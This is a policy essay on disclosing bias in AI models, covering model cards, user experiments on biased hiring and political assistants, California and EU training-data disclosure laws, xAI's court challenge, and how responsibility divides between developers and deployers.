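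Other responses are harder. A platform could lower the threshold so that the classifier catches more images of Black children, but it would then flag more harmless pictures of everyone. It could also switch to a competitor's classifier, but Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no other developer has published a card for one, so nobody can tell whether the gap would be smaller.

### Why a narrow classifier is easier to document

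Like Perspective, the child-protection classifier gives answers that a tester can mark as right or wrong. Every user must also choose a threshold and decide what to do with flagged images, so OpenAI knew in advance which decisions the card had to inform.

The developer of a language model doesn't know what decisions its customers will use the model to make. Even if bias in hiring has been measured accurately, an employer has no corresponding setting to adjust. The employer needs to know whether the measured bias carries over to its own jobs, applicants and instructions, which usually requires another test.

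Some difficulties remain even when the subject is narrow. According to ROOST, OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video, and the classifier did worse on the youngest children. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the groups on the card may not best explain the errors. Most outsiders can't repeat the test, because possessing the images is a crime. The card therefore calls for shared, independent tests.

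### When outsiders publish the results

Rodriguez and colleagues base their claim that transparency has already reduced racial bias in image recognition on Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023). In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades reported how often software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misclassified the gender of people in photographs. It named the companies and gave separate results for darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months. When Raji and a colleague repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

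They also tested two companies that the first audit left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Without earlier results for those two products, the comparison can't show how much the companies named in the first audit would have improved without publicity. It does suggest that they had not simply improved along with the rest of the industry.

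This is probably the best evidence that publicizing a specific bias can lead developers to fix it. But outsiders chose the test and published the results, and they named rival products, which customers could compare. A developer writing its own card can leave out an embarrassing group or choose a flattering measure, as Perspective's developers did, probably unintentionally, when they used pinned AUC in their card. It's also easier to repeat a test of gender classification than a test of everything an employer might do with a language model.

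There is less evidence that deployers act on what developers publish, because neither the RiskRAG studies nor the experiment by Liang and colleagues tracked what people did after choosing or downloading a model.

### Recruiters with a biased assistant

If a deployer keeps a biased model and asks its staff to check the recommendations, the staff have to resist the bias themselves. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. The study had 528 Americans choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI, and analysed 1,526 decisions.

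For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and helped to hide the purpose of the study. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate bias was either the average bias the researchers had measured in three real models or an equal bias in the opposite direction. With severe bias, the AI recommended candidates of only one race. The table shows the results for eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

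| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally when they worked alone, but they copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. Following the severely biased AI completely would have raised the share favouring White candidates from 49% to 100%, but it rose to 90%, so human judgement removed about a fifth of the bias. This is worrying because human review is common. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which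 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson and colleagues did not warn participants about the AI's bias. They told them only that the study was about whether the AI's recommendations resembled human choices and saved time. Each participant saw the severely biased AI's recommendations for just one job, which isn't enough to tell a preference from a coincidence. A model card could have revealed the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that human review is a poor safeguard when reviewers know nothing about the bias, but it does not show whether knowing would help.

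A low opinion of the AI may not be enough to stop people from following its bias. For the well-paid jobs, even participants who later rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when participants had no AI. But the researchers didn't assign these opinions at random, and participants could think the AI was bad without knowing which group it was biased against.

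The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. These tests measure how quickly people connect, for example, a racial group with high status, and companies often use them in training. The University of Washington describes a 13% drop in bias, but the results in the paper are less clear. Black candidates were chosen more often for well-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came mainly from participants choosing fewer Asian men for low-paid jobs. I wouldn't rely on the test as a safeguard.

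### Noticing a slant in a chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied political bias in a similar way. They had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions, and participants didn't know that theirs might have a slant.

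In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. So the chatbots influenced even people who probably disagreed with them.

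The other task was about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On conservative causes, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for those who used the neutral one.

Of the participants with a slanted chatbot, 54% noticed the slant, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't. This suggests warnings might not help, though the experiment didn't include an explicit one. Fisher and colleagues point out that the comparison between these two groups wasn't randomised and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. A strongly slanted conversation might also be easier to recognise and more persuasive, which would hide any benefit of noticing. People who said they knew more than most about AI were slightly less affected in some comparisons, but the researchers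 treat this as an idea for further study.

### Experiments with an explicit warning

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some saw a list of arguments in favour of testing, and some had an assistant that kept suggesting phrases in favour of it. People with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a smaller effect. Views shifted even among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its suggestions.

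In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the essay and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. The researchers had expected the warning to work, partly because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

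Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". These participants didn't see the bias, so they could hardly correct for it.

The warning's specificity matters, but published descriptions of it differ. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes a warning about possible misinformation. But Scientific American also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they told people the AI would be biased. If the warning was vague, the disclaimers that developers copy from one model card to another would probably fail too, but a warning that gave the direction and size of the bias might work better. Williams-Ceci also wonders whether people need to see a warning next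 to each biased suggestion. A model card can't do that unless the deployer puts the information into its product.

Warnings have also worked less well than hoped in research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which people watched a video and then judged whether a man was guilty of a crime. As its title suggests, the fake videos still influenced people who had seen a warning. A fake confession is quite different from a bias in hiring, but in both cases people have to disregard something they have already taken in.

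Information about bias can change what people think of AI. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants saw evidence of bias in image generators in one of two formats. Their trust in AI outputs fell by 0.42 points on a rating scale with one format and 0.60 with the other, and their belief that AI treats groups equally fell even more. The study measured attitudes and intentions, but not whether participants made fairer decisions. The results from Wilson and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about assuming they would.

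The experiments are a strong argument against relying on staff or customers to correct the bias after being warned about it. A company that knows about the bias can do more than a person already writing an essay with the assistant, because it can refuse to buy the assistant.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who could examine the jar closely. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, their suggestions averaged $16.48. When advisers earned more for high guesses and kept this secret, the average was $20.16. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the average rose to $24.16.

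The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off. An adviser might exaggerate more after disclosure because he expects the listener to discount what he says, or because he feels the listener has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found support for both explanations. It also found that people were better at discounting biased advice when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

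Disclosure doesn't always backfire. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports a different advice experiment, with the result stated in the title. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose any conflict, more of them avoided having one, and their advice became less biased. The original result therefore seems to depend on advisers being unable to avoid the conflict.

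The analogy with model cards is only partial, because an adviser can raise her estimate at any moment, whereas writing about a trained model doesn't make it more biased. The equivalent would be a developer that spends less on cleaning its data or testing its next model because it expects a warning to excuse the remaining faults. That could happen, but these experiments don't test it. The study by Sah and Loewenstein suggests that a developer might instead fix a problem first if it knows it will have to publish a bad result.

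The analogy works better for readers of model cards. The guessers knew that the advice was probably too high, but not by how much. An employer who reads only a vague disclaimer knows even less. A card that reports a model's measured bias, along with the same measurement for a rival model, gives the employer something like the unbiased advice that helped people in the 2011 experiments.

### How losses add up

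A card can fail at several points, and even modest losses add up. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that a card is specific enough, an 80% chance that the deployer then reads it, an 80% chance that a deployer who reads it understands it, and an 80% chance that one who understands it takes effective action. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that the card prevents the harm is

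0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

or 41%. Making sure that every deployer reads the card would raise this only to 51%.

The result depends heavily on the last step. Suppose the deployer's only response is to have staff check the model's recommendations, and this removes a fifth of the bias, as it did with the severely biased AI. The result is then 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10%. If the deployer instead reliably replaces the model with a fair one, the result is 51%.

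The best objection to this calculation is that more than one person may read the card. Suppose an outside researcher also reads it, has the same chances as the deployer at each later step, and succeeds or fails independently. If the card is specific, the chance that at least one of them prevents the harm is 1 − (1 − 0.8³)², or 76%. Including the 80% chance that the card is specific lowers this to 61%. More readers would help, but the total can't exceed 80% because they all depend on the same card. If only three in ten cards were specific enough to act on, the two readers would prevent the harm about 23% of the time.

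## Would a legal duty to disclose training data be enough?

A law could fix some weaknesses of voluntary model cards by requiring every developer to publish information under the same headings and punishing those who publish nothing or lie. California and the European Union already require developers to describe their training data, although neither law focuses on bias.

### What the rules require

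California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their own website. The law exempts a few systems, such as those used only to operate aircraft. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the statute, which lists twelve topics the summary must cover. The table shows what someone worried about bias could learn from detailed and honest answers.

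| Topics | What a reader could learn about bias |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Whether the text came from a forum known for abuse |
| Types of data | Perhaps which languages or kinds of writing are common |
| Cleaning or other changes, and their purpose | Whether the developer filtered out toxic text |
| Synthetic data | Whether another model wrote some of the text |
| Collection period; how the data serves the system's purpose | Very little |
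| Number of data points; copyright status; purchase or licence; personal information; aggregate consumer information; date of first use | Almost nothing |

A developer could cover all twelve topics truthfully without disclosing how much of the text is abusive or how it describes any group of people.

This is strange because bias was one of the reasons for the law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed. A judiciary committee thought disclosure would help reduce bias, and the California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. Opponents complained about trade secrets and vague definitions. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the data's size as a general range.

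The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), describing the size and type of the data, where it came from and how they processed it. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as an example of the people the summary should help.

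The form has a box for the removal of illegal content. Some racist text is illegal in parts of Europe, but most stereotypes are legal, and the form has no box for those. It also lets developers give the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one collection in that range could be 10,000 times the size of another. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges.

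The EU's penalties are stricter than its disclosure requirements. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

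The US government can also demand documents as a customer. In December 2025, after President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" earlier that year, the Office of Management and Budget issued purchasing guidance (memorandum M-26-04). Agencies buying language models should get at least an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance defines "unbiased" as truthful and ideologically neutral, so a vendor could provide everything on the list without testing how its model treats job applicants.

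### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in about 250 words. OpenAI writes that it tries to reduce the amount of personal information in its data, but otherwise describes its processing only as "a variety of techniques" that improve performance and accuracy. The summary doesn't mention toxic or biased text, and its last line refers readers to OpenAI's system cards, which are voluntary.

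Anthropic's California document is the most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues compared. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that Anthropic addresses the twelve topics one by one and describes its web crawler, the software that collects pages. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names any dataset. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a detector rated Anthropic's document as entirely AI-generated, and that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Detectors make mistakes, and a model can write an accurate document. But if the detector was right, writing this one probably did little to make anyone at the company think about the data.

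Google posted one short statement for products ranging from advertising to YouTube. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data.

The European summaries are longer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but doesn't explain what OpenAI counted as unsafe or how much it removed. In the optional box for other information about processing, OpenAI wrote "N/A". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword-based rules. The word list used for C4 was also a keyword-based rule, and it removed a large share of the documents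 in African American English. Readers can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI's rules have a similar fault.

One useful detail in the same summary is that OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that wrote some of the training data. Cloud and colleagues recommended tracking which models wrote training data, because a model can pick up traits from another model's output. OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name.

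Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models. Google names no public dataset. In the box for the most relevant domain names, it lists "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" instead of websites. It says its filtering "may" remove harmful material, including pornographic and violent content. Readers can't tell whether Google removed any such material for a particular model, let alone racist abuse.

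The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), its researchers complain that no developer listed the particular websites it crawled, although the form has a box for this. They also found that xAI described no relevant measures in the box about illegal content.

The grading method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Each summary gets one grade for how clear and complete it is and another for how much it helps people exercise their rights. The table gives some of the 64 results in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

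| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The method focuses on copyright and data protection, so even an A+ doesn't mean that a summary would help someone find bias.

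The law has at least made some companies publish summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues' preprint covers the five they could find by January 12, 2026. The lab had found 39 by August 7, just after enforcement began, and its latest count is 80. New models account for part of the growth, but the threat of a fine probably mattered too. The lab still lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary and apparently don't.

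### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation, which would violate the Fifth. It also calls the law too vague. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

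On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The duty to disclose therefore remains in force, and no court has made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

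California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from, but are too general to expose a trade secret. These arguments are in tension. OpenAI's 250-word summary probably gave away no secrets, but nobody could use it to trace a bias. If California demanded enough detail for that, xAI would have a stronger case. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

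The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California. The institute, which campaigns for free speech, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can weaken that control. This is a good reason to have such laws, but it doesn't show that California requires companies to disclose the information people need.

### Describing data and giving access to it

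Shen and colleagues, a group at Stanford, separate descriptions of data from access to the data itself.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the datasets | Sources, size and filtering |
| 1b | Facts about how the developer obtained them | Licences, consent and the pay of data workers |
| 2a | Answers about whether a particular item is included | A novelist checks for her book |
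| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample of documents |
| 2c | All of the data | A full copy to search and analyse |

AB 2013 and the EU summary require only descriptions of the training data. A description may be enough to tell whether the developer used a variety of sources, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to check whether the data represents a group fairly. Shen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between a law's aim and its requirements a *specification gap*.

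They also argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. It isn't necessary because a developer can correct for an imbalance. For example, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. If a developer gave each of those documents about 14 times the normal weight in training, they would count for about 1%. A summary that gave only the original share would overstate the imbalance in training. Neither law requires developers to disclose every such choice, because some are part of the training method, not the data.

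It isn't sufficient because people really do write prejudiced things, and a perfectly representative sample would include them in the same proportion.

This is a strong objection to relying on a law about data alone, and it fits the evidence on GPT-3.5 and later models, whose bias in hiring changed direction. But training data is still useful evidence. If a model treats speakers of a dialect badly, and an auditor can see that the developer's filter deleted most of those speakers' writing, the auditor has found a likely cause for the developer to fix.

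### What food labels suggest about enforcement

People often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point to problems with the accuracy and enforcement of those labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

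American consumers have no general federal right to sue over a false label, so competitors sometimes sue instead. In 2014, the Supreme Court let the juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a drink advertised as containing pomegranate. At the time, regulators were pursuing POM over health claims it had made for its products.

A vitamin count is also much easier to check than a claim about training data. A laboratory can buy the juice and test it, but somebody questioning a language model can't establish whether the developer used a particular document. The model may never repeat a text it learned from, and it may combine fragments of other texts into an exact copy of a passage that wasn't in its data. Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can enforce an *enforcement gap*.

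AB 2013 is particularly weak on enforcement. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At $2,500 each, it would take 600,000 violations to reach the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a copyright case. Courts might find a large number of violations, and California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Even so, a company might reasonably decide that a vague summary is safer than one that helps somebody sue it.

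Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. To sue under the unfair competition law, a person must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. A rejected job applicant would have to show that the missing summary cost him money, not just that the model was biased, and he usually wouldn't have read the summary anyway.

### When accurate disclosure changes nothing

Shen and colleagues also describe an *impact gap*, which would remain even if every summary were detailed and true. American home buyers can face 50 different federal disclosure forms, and this hasn't stopped predatory lending. Likewise, few people could understand a complete account of a model's data. Customers may also have no real alternative, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can get.

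Companies can also adapt to a disclosure rule without doing what its supporters wanted. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because producers risked less by listing sesame than by leaving it out. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. Similarly, a developer that warns of every conceivable bias can't be accused of hiding anything, but its customers have no way to tell which warnings matter.

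Food labels are an imperfect comparison because companies that buy AI systems are more likely than shoppers to have someone who can understand a technical document. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for specialists such as journalists, academics and charities, who can explain them to everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does some of this. It compared dozens of documents that hardly any customer would have found, and the news site Euractiv reported the results. But the lab could grade only what companies had written, not the data itself.

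### Why the developer chose the data

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a more detailed list of contents would show what is in a dataset but not why it is there. A web crawler, for instance, can't collect every page, so somebody has to decide which pages it visits first. Orr points to research suggesting that these decisions can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. People who write elsewhere or in other languages then have less influence on the model, although nobody deliberately excluded them.

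Orr also objects that developers write their documentation afterwards and present their work as a tidy sequence of steps, though teams actually improvise and change their minds. Readers don't learn that the developers could have chosen differently, so it is harder for the people affected to challenge those choices.

The toxicity experiments support part of this argument. A list of the training data's contents would not show whether a developer kept abusive text for a good reason or was careless and never checked for it.

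However, requiring developers to give reasons for choosing their data may not help much. AB 2013 already makes them explain how the data serves the system's purpose. OpenAI's explanation is that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any text. An employer deciding whether to use a model also needs to know how it treats job applicants more than why its developer trained it on a particular website. Reasons are most useful to someone who can check them against what happened, such as an auditor who can read the developer's internal records from the time.

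### What outsiders can do with open data

Supporters of disclosure can reply that, besides informing customers, it was always meant to let researchers audit the data, give people evidence for lawsuits and show which companies are more open than others. The European summaries have made it possible to compare companies' openness. Whether researchers can also audit the data depends on how much outsiders can see, and fully open datasets are the best place to test this.

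The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace searches the data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Anyone can also download the documents, run a toxicity classifier on them and count how often a group appears in abusive text. Outsiders know only that OpenAI filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data for safety.

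Open data has already exposed faults. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 before and after filtering and found that its word list had deleted the writing of some groups far more than that of others. No summary under AB 2013 or the EU rules would have revealed this disparity, because a developer could truthfully have written that it had removed pages with offensive words. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found suspected child abuse images through LAION-5B, an open list of links to billions of pictures, and its makers quickly took it offline.

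An auditor with a complete copy of the training data would still have to test the model, because finding an abusive page doesn't show how the model will behave. OLMoTrace can help someone trace a quotation, but a preference for White applicants may come from millions of passages that each look harmless.

Open data also depends on volunteers to check it, and a serious bias may go unnoticed for years if no researcher happens to look for it. A developer that publishes its data risks embarrassment when outsiders find faults in it, while competitors that keep their data secret avoid that risk, though their data may have the same faults. This is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose, which would put every developer in the same position, but only if the duty gave outsiders enough access to find those faults.

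### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Developers mostly cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding detail, and the argument has some force. Companies spend heavily to find out which mixture of data works best, and a rival who knew the full mixture could copy it for much less. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors decide what to collect.

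Concern about competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold information about bias than to withhold the dataset itself. Suppose a developer published the share of its documents that a named classifier rates as toxic, the share its filter removed for each major dialect, and the results of a test with job applications. A competitor couldn't reconstruct the dataset from those figures. It might learn that a certain filter works badly, but the public would probably benefit from knowing that too.

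Developers can keep training data secret from the public and still let some outsiders inspect it. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect the company's training data. An auditor could likewise inspect the data under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the findings.

Fear of copyright lawsuits probably explains much of developers' vagueness about their data sources. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Even a developer that has done nothing wrong can fear a suit, because the law is unsettled and a defence is expensive. But a copyright owner whose work a company used unlawfully has a good claim to know, so the public has little reason to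 protect this secrecy. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't justify withholding test results, which needn't identify any copyrighted work.

Privacy is a better reason not to publish everything. Web data contains names, addresses and old forum posts that people may regret, and a complete searchable copy would make them easier to find. But privacy is a weaker reason to deny auditors access, and it doesn't apply to statistics about groups.

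### What a useful disclosure would contain

A disclosure rule aimed at bias should start by giving auditors samples of the data. The samples needn't be large compared with the whole. To estimate the share *p* of documents that are toxic to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

If about 2% of documents are toxic, an auditor who wants to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points needs to sample about 75,000 documents, whether the full collection has a hundred million or ten billion. This sample size accounts only for sampling error, and the classifier's mistakes add further error.

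Such a sample would be too small for studying rare groups. If African American English were as rare in the data as it is in C4, the sample would contain only about 53 documents in the dialect. Getting 1,000 would take a sample of roughly 1.4 million. The auditor would also need to search the full dataset for particular groups and dialects. A sample from before filtering would be just as important, because the final data doesn't include the documents that the filter deleted.

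The disclosure should also contain separate test results for each group, both for the data and for the finished model. An average across all groups could hide faults, as it did with Perspective. The results for the data can help a developer find the cause of a bias, while those for the model are more useful to a deployer. A common set of tests would let an employer compare models, but developers would soon learn to do well on any fixed set. Auditors should therefore be free to add their own tests, including tests for biases the developer hasn't thought of, such as dialect prejudice.

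Outsiders would have to verify all of this. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could choose only clean documents. The auditor also needs to know that the data on the developer's computers is the data it used for training. Shen and colleagues suggest research on cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of its dataset before training. If the developer later swapped in a cleaner version, the fingerprint wouldn't match. A fingerprint alone doesn't prove that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else, so the auditor would also need proof covering each step of training.

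Someone would need the authority and staff to do this work. The European Commission does not plan to audit the content of training data. It can act on complaints or warnings from its panel of independent experts, but a person who suspects that a filter removed text in her dialect can't check without access to the data.

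## Is a developer who has disclosed a risk less to blame for the harm?

Suppose an employer downloads an open-weight language model and uses it to rank job applicants. The developer has written in the model card that the model "may reflect social biases". The employer reads this, does no tests, and interviews the ten highest-ranked applicants. A well-qualified man comes fourteenth because the model marks him down for the dialect he writes in. He has never seen the card and doesn't know the employer used a model.

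The developer could reply that it gave fair warning. Whether this is a good moral defence is a separate question from whether the man could win a lawsuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay on blame for computer errors, "Accountability in a Computerized Society", uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if they helped to cause it by doing something faulty (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022). They are accountable if they step forward to answer for the harm. The developer of the hiring model might use its warning to dispute that it meets either part of this definition of blame. It could argue that the employer's informed choice caused the rejection,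 or that releasing an imperfect model with a warning is not faulty.

Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for such harms. So many people work on a system that nobody can tell whose mistake mattered, which she called the problem of "many hands". Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And companies claim ownership of software but deny liability for it. A warning about unspecified bias resembles the excuse about bugs, because it presents the fault as something all language models have. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, point out that ideas of what is inevitable can change. Computer scientists could have accepted unfair predictions as unavoidable, but many developed ways to reduce the unfairness.

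### Why responsibility might move to the employer

The developer may not know that an employer is using its model for hiring, since the same model can write poems or summarise meetings. The employer knows what the jobs are, who is applying and what happens to the applicants ranked lowest. It could have had staff read the applications, but it chose the model after reading a warning. Similarly, when a factory lets its workers breathe the fumes from an accurately labelled solvent, we mostly blame the factory rather than the chemical company that sold it.

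The employer can also test the model on its own job applications. The simplest test is to change the names. Testing for dialect takes more work, because somebody has to write each application in two dialects, but a large employer could do it.

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for harmful uses and cut off a customer, but it can't do either once it publishes the weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends considering how a model is released when dividing responsibility. On this view, an employer that runs a model from published weights should take on more responsibility because it has more control.

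A similar idea exists in law. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and the end user, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug, can break the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. But a doctor is trained to understand the warning and has a duty to the patient, while an employer may have neither the training nor much concern for the applicants it rejects.

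Refusing to release imperfect models would also make bias harder to study. Every large language model has some bias, so a developer that waited for a perfect one would never publish anything, and researchers would have to rely on whatever access companies chose to sell them. Kondapally and colleagues, for example, needed Meta's published weights to retrain Llama 3.1 8B and see whether its dialect prejudice would go away. If developers took all the blame for what other people did with their models, fewer of them would publish.

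### Why responsibility might stay with the developer

In 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, a brief on the EU's planned AI Act. Its lead writers included Timnit Gebru, who had also led the work on datasheets. The brief argued against a proposed exception for developers of models with many uses. The exception would have let a developer avoid certain duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

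The brief's main objection is that only the developer controls how it collects data and designs the model, so it shouldn't be able to pass on the blame for those choices with a standard disclaimer. Companies that build on the model usually can't inspect the training data. A developer that can escape responsibility with a disclaimer also has less reason to look for problems before release. The brief compares such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform people about how companies use their data.

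The developer in the hiring example can't plausibly say it didn't foresee that some employer would use its model to screen résumés, even if it didn't know which one. The brief names résumé screening as a high-risk use of general-purpose models, and Bender and Friedman had used it as an example five years earlier.

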